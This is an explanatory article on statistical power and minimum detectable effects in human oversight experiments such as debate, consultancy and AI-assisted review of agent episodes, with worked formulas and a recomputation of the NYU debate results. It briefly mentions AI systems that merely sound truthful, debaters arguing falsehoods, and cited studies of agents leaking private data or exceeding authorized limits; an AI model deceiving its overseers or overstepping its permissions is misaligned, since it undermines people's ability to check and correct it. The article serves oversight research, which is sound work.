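# Minimum detectable effects in small-sample human oversight experiments

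## What oversight experiments measure and why their samples are small

A human oversight experiment tests whether some form of help lets people judge an AI system's work more accurately. Researchers gather answers, or longer pieces of work, whose correctness they already know, and ask people, called judges, to decide which are correct. They vary the help the judges get, for instance by providing an AI assistant for some judgments and nothing for others. Each way of judging is called a condition, and the gain is the difference in accuracy between two conditions, in percentage points.

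Most published experiments use questions that a judge can settle in minutes, but the work that people now want to check is often much longer. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. A long agent episode is the full record of an agent's work on a task that would take a skilled person hours or days. Suppose a team has 30 such episodes for each of two conditions and wants to know whether an AI assistant makes its reviewers more accurate. If the assistant raised their accuracy from 60% to almost 100%, the study would very probably detect the improvement. An increase from 60% to 75% would also make the assistant a useful tool, but the study would miss it about three times in four.

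*Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) describes a planned experiment in which people will review code changes that agents have written. The reviewers will see the change alone, the agent's raw record, or selected evidence from that record.

### Judging work that one cannot fully check

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe scalable oversight as the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. The problem matters for training as well as for checking, because developers train language models partly on human ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training will produce models that merely sound truthful.

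To learn whether assistance helped people oversee an AI system, an experiment needs someone who knows the right answers, but the problem under study concerns work that people cannot check. Researchers usually get around this with sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues developed into a working design. The AI system sits between two groups: non-experts, who are less knowledgeable about the task than the system, and experts, who are more knowledgeable. The non-experts do the task with whatever help the experiment provides, but they may not consult the experts, who only mark the result at the end. In an example that Bowman and colleagues take from Cotra, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a clinician or opening a medical text.

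Researchers often do without live experts. Bowman and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from existing datasets and scored participants against the answers in those datasets. Michael and colleagues created a gap in knowledge by having judges answer questions about a short story they could not read, while the people advising them had the full text.

The help comes in several forms. In a debate, two experts or AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge decides between them. The hope is that lies are harder to sustain than to refute, so both sides have a reason to avoid false claims that their opponent could expose. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single expert who argues for one answer. They assigned that answer at random, so the consultant was right half the time and a judge who always believed the consultant did no better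 than guessing. They meant this as a worst case of learning from an adviser one cannot trust.

The team with 30 episodes has assisted judging in mind. In this form, the judge works with an AI system that converses, writes critiques or summarizes, and no second system argues the other side. The AI is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025), for example, examines judges who see the output of a system they know to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Such a judge can do fairly well by agreeing with everything, so assistance is worth having only if it helps the judge do better than that.

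Experiments on debate have mostly reported judge accuracy, the share of judgments that match the known correct answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, think this is the wrong measure. When models mostly tell the truth, as current ones do, a judge who believes every answer will score well without overseeing anything. They would rather measure how much better an AI system does with the judge when it argues for the truth than for a falsehood. *Information Needs in Code Review* objects instead that accuracy can hide the most worrying failure, the approval of incorrect changes, and makes that its primary measure. That seems right for safety purposes, but it shrinks the usable sample. If half of the team's 30 episodes per condition contain faulty work, only 15 can reveal a wrongful approval.

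### Significance, power and the minimum detectable effect

Suppose the team runs its study and reviewers judge 18 of 30 episodes correctly without the assistant and 22 of 30 with it, an observed gain of 13 percentage points. If the assistant were useless and every reviewer had a 60% chance of judging each episode correctly, luck alone would still produce a gap of four or more episodes, in either direction, in about a third of such studies. The 13-point gain is therefore weak evidence that the assistant has any effect.

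The significance level is the rate of false alarms that researchers agree to tolerate before they see the data, by convention 5%. A result is statistically significant if a useless assistant would produce a gap at least that large no more than 5% of the time. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that this calculation also assumes, among other things, that nobody picked the analysis for its result. With 18 correct judgments in the unaided condition, the aided reviewers would need 25 to pass the standard test for comparing two proportions.

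The opposite error is missing a real gain. A study's power is the probability that it finds a statistically significant difference when a true difference of a stated size exists. For a true improvement from 60% to 75%, the team's power is a little under 25%, so the team would miss the improvement about three times in four.

One can also choose the power first and calculate how large a gain would have to be to reach it. That gain is the minimum detectable effect, or MDE. *Minimum Detectable Effects* (Bloom, 1995) recommended it as a simple way to report how sensitive an experiment is, using examples from social programs. If a job-training experiment has an MDE of $500 at 80% power, and the training truly raises earnings by $500, the experiment has an 80% chance of a significant result. The MDE is in the outcome's original units, dollars there and percentage points here, so a reader can compare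 it directly with what a program or an assistant might plausibly achieve. With 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, the team's MDE is roughly 30 points.

A two-sided test allows for harm as well as benefit. Bloom favored one-sided tests, which can detect smaller effects, because people who run a program mainly need to know whether it works as intended. That argument is weaker for oversight, because a persuasive but mistaken assistant could make judges worse, and a developer would want to know.

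The MDE describes a design before any data come in, but it is easy to misread as a cutoff for results, a mistake that MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* warns against. In the team's case, 25 correct against 18 is a gain of 23 points, which is statistically significant even though it is well below the MDE of 30. The MDE has to be higher than the significance threshold because estimates scatter around the true gain. The true gain must be about 30 points for four studies in five to produce an estimate above the threshold.

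A confidence interval gives the range of true gains that fit the data reasonably well. For 22 correct against 18, the 95% interval runs from about −10 to +37 points. If researchers computed such intervals in very many studies, and their assumptions held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The 95% therefore describes the method, not the probability that this particular interval contains the true value.

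The phrase "no significant difference" is accurate for the team's result but can mislead. The data are compatible with an assistant that does nothing, but they fit a true gain of 25 points slightly better than no gain. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* explains that a non-significant result may reflect a true absence of effect, a real effect that the study was too weak to detect, or something ambiguous. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimate that between 76% and 85% of such articles treat the finding as a sign of no effect.

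Arguing that an assistant makes no meaningful difference requires a separate analysis. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends confidence intervals and equivalence tests, among other tools. In an equivalence test, the team decides beforehand which gains are too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. A confidence interval 47 points wide could hardly show that an assistant makes no meaningful difference.

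### Why researchers do not simply collect more judgments

Each judgment takes human time, and the time rises steeply with the length of the work. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), a judging session took about 11 minutes. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports that grading one AI agent's attempt to replicate a machine-learning paper can take an expert tens of hours. A judge who only accepts or rejects an episode might be quicker than an expert who grades it in detail, but at 20 hours each, the team's 60 reviews would still take 30 working weeks.

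Experiments also can't use just anyone as a judge. Rahman and colleagues needed people with particular prior beliefs and screened 650 candidates to find 68. Long episodes require judges with subject expertise and a lot of patience. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes agent records that run to hundreds or thousands of pages, in which a reviewer must connect events that are far apart. In one run it analyzes, the agent launched sub-agents 79 times, and the whole run generated 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

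In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to work on the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked the paper's authors to grade the results. Because grading took days, the study could cover only two papers. It was designed to measure the agents rather than the reviewers, but a team testing an assistant would also need days of grading for every episode in both conditions.

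Besides the judges' time, these experiments require someone to establish the correct answers first. For short questions, researchers can often use an existing answer key, but a new agent episode doesn't have one. Starace and colleagues wrote a grading scheme for each of their 20 papers with one of its authors, and each scheme took several weeks. Experts also disagree. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI systems on professional work, specialists spent over an hour on average on each comparison of finished pieces and agreed with each other 71% of the time. An answer key based on one expert's opinion will therefore contain mistakes. Random mistakes in the key shrink the measured difference between conditions, so researchers need more episodes to detect the same gain.

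Someone who has already judged an episode also cannot judge it afresh with the assistant switched on. Michael and colleagues let each participant judge only one question about any given story, because information revealed in one session could give away the answer in another. The team therefore cannot make the most direct comparison, between the same person's judgments of the same episode with and without help, and must find more reviewers, more episodes, or both.

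Automation relieves some of this. Starace and colleagues built an automated grader that costs about $66 per attempt, and similar tools could help prepare answer keys. They cannot replace the judges, because the experiment measures the accuracy of human judges. Taking longer to collect a larger sample is also a poor option. Pilditch and colleagues observe that reviewers' time cannot keep up with the volume of agent records and the pace of new models. A team that spends a year building its sample may end up with a precise estimate for an assistant that is no longer in use.

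## How small a gain tens of episodes can detect

To calculate a study's MDE, researchers need to know how many judgments each condition will have and roughly how accurate the judges are without help. For the team with 30 episodes per condition and reviewers who are right 60% of the time on their own, the MDE is 31 percentage points.

### Deriving the formula

An unaided reviewer judges an episode correctly with probability p. If each correct judgment scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0, the variance of the score, a measure of scatter, is p(1 − p). At 60% accuracy, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It peaks at 0.25 when accuracy is 50% and falls to zero at 100%, where every judgment scores 1.

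Averaging n independent judgments divides the variance by n, so accuracy measured on 30 episodes has a variance of 0.24/30 = 0.008. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.089, which means measured accuracy will typically differ from true accuracy by about 9 percentage points.

A gain is the difference between two measured accuracies, and luck affects both of them. If the two conditions are independent, their variances add. When both have roughly the same accuracy, the standard error of the difference is

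√(2p(1 − p)/n)

For the team this is √0.016 = 0.126, or about 13 points.

The remaining step is to decide how many standard errors the true gain must span. If the same study were run thousands of times with large enough samples, the measured gains would form a bell curve centered on the true gain. If the assistant has no effect, the center is zero and 95% of the studies land within 1.96 standard errors of it. A result is therefore significant in a two-sided 5% test when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

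A true gain of exactly 1.96 standard errors would put half the studies above that threshold and half below, so power would be only 50%. To get 80% of the studies above it, the center has to move up by another 0.84 standard errors, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center. The two multipliers add up to 2.8:

MDE ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the baseline accuracy and n is the number of judgments in each condition, not in the whole study. The formula assumes independent judgments, but several judgments by the same reviewer, or of the same episode, usually provide less information than the same number of independent judgments.

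The calculation is standard, and Bloom applied it to both yes-or-no and continuous outcomes. J-PAL, a center that runs randomized trials of anti-poverty programs, gives a general version in its guide *Power calculations* that also allows for conditions of unequal size. An even split gives the lowest MDE for a fixed total. J-PAL takes its multipliers from Student's t distribution, which is slightly wider than the bell curve in small samples, but with 60 judgments in all this only raises the multiplier from 2.80 to 2.85. For quick estimates, the World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* reduces the formula to 2.8/√N, where N is the total number of judgments across both conditions. This approximation works when accuracy is between about 30% and 70%, and it gives the team an MDE of 36 percentage points.

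Both shortcuts overstate the team's MDE somewhat, because they treat the two conditions as equally scattered. With p at 60%, the formula above gives 35 points, which would take aided accuracy to 95%. At 95% the variance of a judgment is only 0.0475, a fifth of what it is at 60%. A more accurate version gives each condition its own variance:

MDE = 1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n) + 0.84 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n)

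In this version, p₁ is the baseline accuracy, p₂ is the aided accuracy (the baseline plus the MDE), and p̄ is the average of the two. The 1.96 term is the significance threshold. It uses a single accuracy because the test starts by assuming the assistant has no effect. The 0.84 term is the extra distance needed for 80% power, and it uses the two accuracies the study would actually be sampling from. Because p₂ depends on the MDE, one has to solve the equation by trial and error or with software.

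### What different sample sizes can detect

The table shows the MDE in percentage points, calculated with the more accurate formula for 80% power and a two-sided 5% test. "None" means that the formula gives an aided accuracy above 100%.

| Judgments per condition | 60% baseline | 75% baseline | 90% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36 | none | none |
| 30 | 31 | 24 | none |
| 50 | 25 | 20 | none |
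| 100 | 18 | 15 | 9 |
| 250 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| 1,100 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Fifty episodes per condition are enough to detect an assistant that raises reviewers' accuracy from a baseline of 75% to 95%. With 30 episodes per condition, the assistant would have to raise accuracy to 99% for the experiment to detect the gain.

The MDE shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times the sample. From a 75% baseline, detecting a 10-point gain takes 250 judgments per condition, and detecting a 5-point gain takes 1,100. This is slightly more than four times as many because aided judges' results vary more at 80% accuracy than at 85%.

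To detect the 15-point improvement it was looking for, from 60% to 75%, the team would need 152 episodes per condition, about five times as many as it has. At 20 hours per review, covering both conditions would take one person roughly three years of full-time work.

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) finds the same pattern in studies where people choose the better of two AI outputs. If people prefer one system 56% of the time, showing that the true rate differs from 50% takes about 730 judgments at 90% power. Oversight experiments need more because they compare two measured accuracies, both uncertain, while Lee compares one measured rate with a fixed 50%. Detecting a 6-point gain from a 50% baseline at 90% power would take around 1,450 judgments in each condition.

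In the table's row for 100 judgments, the MDE falls from 18 points at a 60% baseline to 9 points at a 90% baseline. Unaided judges at 60% make 40 errors in every 100 judgments, and an 18-point gain removes fewer than half of them. At 90% they make only 10, and a 9-point gain removes nearly all of them. So if what matters is the share of the remaining errors an assistant prevents, it is harder to show that the assistant helps when the judges are already good.

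### When even perfect judging may go undetected

The cells marked "none" raise the question of what would happen if the assistant were perfect. The normal approximation is poor here, but Fisher's exact test counts the possible outcomes directly. It takes the total number of wrong judgments in the study as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them between the conditions at least as unevenly as observed.

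Take 20 episodes per condition, a 75% baseline and an assistant that makes every aided judgment correct. Suppose the unaided reviewers make four mistakes. If the assistant were really useless, those four mistakes could have fallen anywhere among the 40 judgments. The probability that all of them land in the unaided condition is

20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37 = 0.053

A two-sided test also counts the opposite outcome, with all four mistakes in the aided condition, so the p-value is 0.106 and the result is not significant. A fifth mistake lowers the p-value to 0.047, just under the 5% threshold, so the result is significant only if the unaided reviewers make at least five mistakes. Five is the expected number from 20 judgments at 75% accuracy, but reviewers will often make fewer by chance. They make five or more in only 59% of studies, so a perfect assistant fails to produce a significant result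 in the other 41%.

Suppose unaided reviewers are right 75% of the time and aided reviewers are always right. With 30 episodes per condition, this test detects the gain only if the unaided reviewers make at least six mistakes, which happens 80% of the time. A rise from 75% to 100% is therefore about the smallest gain that 30 episodes can detect, and no larger gain is possible from 75%.

A high baseline makes even the largest possible gain hard to detect. If unaided reviewers are right 90% of the time, only 7% of studies with 30 episodes per condition would detect an assistant that raised accuracy to 100%. With 50 episodes per condition, 38% would.

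The same problem affects the approval of faulty work, where the team may have only 15 faulty episodes per condition. Suppose unaided reviewers catch 60% of the faulty episodes and aided reviewers catch all of them. Fisher's test would detect the difference 78% of the time. It would detect a smaller improvement, such as a rise from 60% to 85%, less often.

### Why the bell curve misleads at these sizes

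With 30 episodes and a 75% baseline, the formula gives 80% power to detect a rise to 99%. An exact calculation over all possible outcomes gives about 70% power with Fisher's test and about 90% with the standard z-test for comparing two proportions.

One reason for the mismatch is that mistakes come in whole numbers, so the real false alarm rate jumps whenever the cutoff moves by one mistake and can't be set to exactly 5%. The other is that observed accuracy scatters asymmetrically when true accuracy is near 100%. At 99% accuracy, 30 judgments contain no mistakes about 74% of the time, and the count can't go lower. A common rule of thumb is to trust the approximation only if each condition is expected to produce at least five correct and five incorrect judgments. Here the aided condition is expected to produce 0.3 incorrect ones. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) similarly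 warns about standard power formulas when outcomes are highly discrete or skewed.

The choice of test can therefore decide the result. Against 18 correct judgments, the team would have needed 25 to pass the z-test and 26 to pass Fisher's test. Fisher's test is more cautious. With 20 episodes per condition and 75% accuracy in both, it gives a false positive in only about 2.4% of studies, well under the accepted 5%, while the z-test gives one in about 5.1%. The extra caution also gives Fisher's test less power. With a 75% baseline, the z-test would detect a perfect assistant in 77% of studies with 20 episodes per condition, and in 96% with 30.

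Boschloo's test is a sensible compromise because it keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% for any baseline and is more powerful than Fisher's. The more lenient z-test helps detect the gain from a perfect assistant, but it does little to help detect a 15-point gain. A team should choose its test before seeing the data, because a borderline result may be significant under one test and not another.

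### Accepting more or less risk of error

The 2.8 in the formula comes from the conventions of 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, but researchers can choose others. The table shows how the MDE changes for the team and for a somewhat larger study with a higher baseline.

| Standard | Multiplier | MDE, 30 per condition, 60% baseline | MDE, 50 per condition, 75% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% power, two-sided 5% test | 2.80 | 31 | 20 |
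| 90% power, two-sided 5% test | 3.24 | 34 | 22 |
| 80% power, one-sided 5% or two-sided 10% test | 2.49 | 28 | 18 |
| 80% power, one-sided 10% test | 2.12 | 24 | 16 |

Raising power from 80% to 90% at the same MDE requires about a third more judgments and cuts the chance of missing a gain of that size from one in five to one in ten. Evidence for Action's *Methods Notes* (2020), guidance from a program that funds health research, recommends reporting calculations for both levels and justifying any one-tailed test.

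A one-sided 5% test and a two-sided 10% test have the same multiplier, because both put the threshold for a benefit at 1.645 standard errors. Only the two-sided test can also detect harm, but under it one in ten assistants with no effect will appear to help or harm. Since an assistant could mislead its reviewers, the two-sided test seems the better way to increase sensitivity, at least when the aim is to decide which assistants deserve a larger study.

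Even the most permissive row gives an MDE of 24 points, which is larger than the 15-point improvement the team cares about.

Power declines gradually below the MDE, falling to 50% for an effect about 70% as large. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, describes effects smaller than the MDE as "more often missed than found", but that is true only below this 70% point. A gain of half the MDE still has a 29% chance of producing a significant result.

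Jarmak points out that when an underpowered study finds a significant effect, it tends to exaggerate the effect's size. In the team's study, a significant result would usually require an observed gap of at least 20 points. If the true gain were 15 points, almost any study that detected it would overstate it.

### MDEs that recent AI papers report

Several AI papers from 2026 report their own MDEs, and at a few dozen runs per condition these are about as large as the simple formula predicts. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested whether emotional stories sway language models that are supposed to apply fixed rules, for example when deciding on a loan. They ran each version of a case 20 times and report an MDE of 44 percentage points, which is what the formula gives at a 50% baseline.

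Chun and Elkins could get around the problem by pooling many cases and models. They collected 16,564 valid responses in their main experiment for a total of $5.35, and the pooled estimate had a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4 points. A team whose judges are human experts has no comparable option.

*Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026), which examines how agents handle requests they may be unable to complete, used 32 cases. It describes that number as sufficient for the differences of more than 30 points that it observed but too small for marginal comparisons, for which it recommends at least 150. In an oversight experiment with two independent conditions and a 60% baseline, 150 judgments per condition would lower the MDE to about 15 points.

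These calculations are easy to get wrong, and the mistakes tend to make a study look more sensitive than it is. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes to compare agents' behavior from matched starting points. An earlier version gave MDEs of 8 to 12 points for its smaller test environments, which have 36 to 48 starting points each. The revised version drops an assumption about how closely the matched results would track each other, and the MDE rises to roughly 20 points or more. The paper now uses those environments only to check the direction of an effect.

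*Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether agents leak private information, reports an MDE of 17.2 points with 50 runs. That figure fits a comparison between one measured leakage rate and a fixed rate of 35%. But the test described in the paper compares two measured rates, which adds the factor of 2 under the square root. With 50 runs in each group, the MDE would be about 23 points.

Matching can lower the MDE, but small samples remain a problem. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect limits on what they are authorized to do, compares results on the same 45 scenarios. Its statistical test uses only the scenarios where the two results differ. If five or fewer differ, no result can be significant, even if all the differences are in the same direction. With 10 differing scenarios, the MDE is about 18 points, and with 45 it is about 42.

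Here too, larger samples lower the minimum detectable effect (MDE) only slowly. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of how agents recover when their tools fail without warning, ran several control comparisons with 114 matched pairs each and found no significant differences. The MDEs were between 17 and 19 points, so the paper warns against taking these results as evidence that the versions perform equally well.

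## The New York University debates: a 10-point gain from 250 sessions

Michael and colleagues collected their debates at New York University between February and August 2023. They took questions from QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions about long texts, and kept only hard ones. Most people who had 45 seconds with the story got these questions wrong, while everyone who read it without a time limit got them right. The stories were science fiction, so judges could rarely guess an answer from general knowledge. Judges nearly always put the odds close to even before they heard any arguments.

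Each question had two possible answers. In a debate, two people who had read the story each defended one answer, in turns of up to 750 characters. Up to 250 of those characters could be quotations, which the software verified as genuine. The judge could question the debaters, and after each round gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. Judges scored higher when they gave the right answer a high probability, with a small deduction for every extra round. Consultants worked alone but had twice the space, so a round contained the same amount of text in both conditions.

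The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with experience in Jewish legal reasoning. In two of the four conditions GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, but the judges were always human.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
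| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

With human debaters, judges were 10 points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, and the paper gives a p-value of 0.04.

### Recomputing the result

The paper's breakdown of judges' mistakes corresponds to 24 wrong judgments in human debate and 25 in human consultancy. Judges were therefore right in 130 of 154 debates and 71 of 96 consultancies, a gap of 10.5 points. If the two methods were equally good, the best estimate of their shared accuracy would be 201 out of 250, or 80.4%, and the standard error of the gap would be

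√(0.804 × 0.196 × (1/154 + 1/96)) = 0.052

The observed gap is 2.03 standard errors from zero, which gives p = 0.043 and matches the published figure.

The 10-point gain is only just statistically significant. One more mistake in the debates would have raised the p-value to 0.059. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of almost exactly 0.05, and a z-test with a continuity correction, a common adjustment for count data, gives 0.06. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 21 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a negligible benefit to a very large one.

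From a 74% baseline, the MDE for these sample sizes is 14 points, more than the gain the study reported. An observed gap of about 10 points is enough for statistical significance, but if the true gain were 10 points, only about half of such studies would find a significant gain.

Michael and colleagues report no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing, but this comparison was no more sensitive than the one with human debaters. Its MDE is between 14 and 15 points, and the 95% interval for debate's advantage runs from −15 to +10, so a gain as large as the one with human debaters remains possible.

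They also conclude that as debaters become more skilled, debate works better and consultancy works worse. Judges of debates were 6 points more accurate with humans arguing than with GPT-4, and judges of consultancies were 6 points less accurate. By the same test, the p-values are 0.22 and 0.33. A more direct check is to compare debate's advantage over consultancy in the two cases. The advantage was 12.6 points larger with humans than with GPT-4, but that difference combines the noise of all four conditions and has a standard error of 8.3 points. The true difference would have to be about 23 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The trend may well be real, since GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence and was bad at lying, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it.

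### Why significant gains tend to be too large

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, use an exaggeration ratio to measure how much significant results from an underpowered study overstate the true effect. One assumes a true effect, imagines repeating the study many times, and keeps only the significant results. The ratio is the average size of those estimates divided by the true effect.

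For the comparison between human debate and human consultancy, the normal approximation gives these values:

| True gain (points) | Power | Average significant gap (points) | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 13 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 15% | 14 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 49% | 14 | 1.4 |
| 14 | 80% | 16 | 1.1 |

If debate truly raises accuracy by 5 points, about 15% of studies this size would find a significant difference, and those studies would report an average gap of nearly 14 points. That average hardly changes as the true gain rises from 3 to 10 points, because the significance threshold largely determines it. A reader who sees only the significant studies would therefore learn little about whether the true gain is closer to 3 points or 10.

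The observed gap of 10.5 points is close to the smallest that could be significant, so most significant results from this design would be larger. If the true gain is 5 points, the study's estimate is about twice as large as it should be. If the true gain is 10 points, the estimate is about right, and reaching significance took some luck.

The calculation depends on the assumed effect, which Gelman and Carlin insist must come from outside the study. In one of their examples, a survey of 2,972 people, the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child. Other research on sex ratios suggested that the true difference was well under 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, statistically significant results from a survey of that size would overstate the effect about eightfold.

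Outside evidence on debate is mixed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used trained AI debaters and an AI judge, and found that debate beat a single consultant by 9 points on both easy and hard questions. Debate's advantage was only 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones over a condition in which the judge heard a consultant for each answer and the two did not respond to each other. A gain of around 10 points over a single consultant is therefore plausible, but much of it may come from hearing both sides rather than from the debaters' rebuttals. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, also notes that Google DeepMind tried debate on other kinds of questions, with a weaker language model as the judge, and did not get positive results.

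Statisticians disagree about how useful the exaggeration ratio is. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, would rather teach researchers about the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would count as significant. In this study, it is about 10 points. In a reply on the same page, Gelman defends the ratio as a way to understand what happens when people select results for significance. Both approaches lead to similar caution about this study.

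The exaggeration arises when people publish or notice a result because it is significant, so its size also depends on how much of this selection took place. This research group had already published two papers in which debate did not help, so it was evidently willing to report null results. Readers may still pay more attention to the study in which debate helped.

### Observed power

Putting the observed gap of 10.5 points back into the power formula gives a power of about 52%. This "observed power" adds no information, because it depends only on the p-value, as Hoenig and Heisey (2001) show in *The Abuse of Power*. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has an observed power of about 50%, whatever the subject or sample size. A non-significant result will normally have low observed power for the same reason, so low observed power cannot help explain why a study found no significant effect.

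The 52% power figure is also too high if the 10-point estimate is exaggerated. If debate's true gain is 5 points, the study's power was 15%.

The MDE of 14 points does not have this problem, because it is calculated from the sample sizes and the baseline accuracy, not the observed gain. The baseline of 74% is an estimate, but changing it to 70% or 78% would only move the MDE to 15 or 13 points. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) makes the related point that a power calculation done after data collection can be valid, depending on where the assumed effect comes from.

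### What supports the result

The p-value was calculated as if the 250 judgments were independent, but many sessions shared a story, a question or a judge. The 154 debates covered just over 100 different questions. Michael and colleagues found that judges' results varied about as much among sessions on the same story or question as across the whole condition, which suggests that the choice of story did not drive the outcome.

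Differences between judges were a more serious concern. Two judges, both authors of the paper, made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them, while the others were right in 94 of 118, or 80%. Excluding the best judges after seeing the results is bound to make the rest look worse, so this does not show that the gain was spurious, but it shows how much a few people can affect the result. In a statistical model that allowed judges to differ in skill, both overall and in each condition, the gain was still statistically significant, but only just (p = 0.0487).

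No such model can fully correct for the order of the sessions. The researchers introduced consultancy only in June, four months after debates began, and by then the participants had much more practice with debates. Some of the 10 points could reflect that practice, and more sessions in the same order would not show how much.

The evidence on efficiency is much stronger. Human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The standard error of that difference is about 0.26 rounds, so the study could detect a difference of 0.7 rounds with 80% power. The observed difference was almost twice that. The 250 sessions were enough here because the difference was large relative to the variation within each condition. Debaters also revealed less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8% in consultancies. Judges showed no sign of losing accuracy by deciding sooner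 and on less evidence.

Shorter sessions are useful if the judge's time limits oversight, although some judges stopped too soon. In 6 of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, they had decided after a single round, before either side could answer the other.

Julian Michael has defended the study as a positive result, though he wished for more data. The researchers expected a clear difference only between human debate and human consultancy, which is a reason to give that comparison more weight than the others, though they did not correct for multiple comparisons. Michael estimated that each human debate took around two person-hours, in addition to the time spent training and supervising participants. To lower the MDE to 10 points, the study would have needed about 260 sessions in each condition, or 270 more in total. If consultancies take as long as debates, those sessions would have required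 about 540 more person-hours. The project had already taken nearly a year from first pilots to final results.

### The earlier short debates

Two earlier experiments by the same research group used questions from the same dataset and found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers, and all of them could look at the full story during that time. Some also saw quotations that writers had selected to support each answer, and others saw the quotations and a short written argument for each answer. The writers did not respond to each other's arguments.

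The published dataset from this far larger study covers 1,472 questions. Three workers judged each question in each condition, for about 4,400 judgments per condition. The MDE would be 2.6 points if all of those judgments were independent, and 4.6 points if the three judgments of a question gave no more information than one. The study could have missed a gain of 2 points but would very probably have detected one of 10.

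The estimates pointed the other way. Workers who saw the arguments were 2 to 5 points less accurate than those who saw only the quotations, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. The quotations themselves raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points compared with the story alone, so the experiment could detect help when there was some.

The MDE alone would not justify that conclusion. Hoenig and Heisey warn against treating a detectable effect as an upper limit on the true effect after a null result, because its calculation doesn't use the observed effect. A confidence interval does use it, and here the interval's upper limit would be barely above zero.

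The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of rebuttals. It used 16 judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group of 32, and allowed them to abstain. In the version that only mildly encouraged abstaining, judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with them, and 72.2% once they had also read the rebuttals. None of these differences was significant.

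The number of judges limits what this study could detect, because its analysis compares each judge's results across conditions. The published statistics for judges' confidence ratings correspond to 13 judges. If the effect of arguments varied across judges with a standard deviation of 10 points, the MDE with 13 judges would be 8 or 9 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it would be about 4. The study could therefore have missed a modest benefit, although the averages show no sign of one.

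These null results are compatible with the later gain because the experiments tested different things. The short debates tested whether arguments help a judge who can skim the story. Michael and colleagues tested whether judges who cannot see the story do better with two opposed advisers than with one who is wrong half the time. They think their debates worked better because judges could ask questions, debaters always had to expect another rebuttal, and judges depended entirely on what the debaters showed them. These explanations are reasonable, but no experiment has varied the features one at a time.

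### The code debates

The group then tried a wider gap in expertise. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people with no programming experience had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. AI systems argued for the answers, either in a debate or as a single consultant. Each pilot had five judges and four questions, with 10 debates and 10 consultancies.

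| Pilot | AI debaters | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Harder questions | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Ten sessions per condition are too few to reliably detect even a very large effect. If judges had been guessing under consultancy, with 50% accuracy, and had been 100% accurate under debate, Fisher's test would have found the difference only 62% of the time, even if all the judgments were independent. But the five judges shared the same four questions, and both wrong judgments in the first set of debates concerned the same piece of code.

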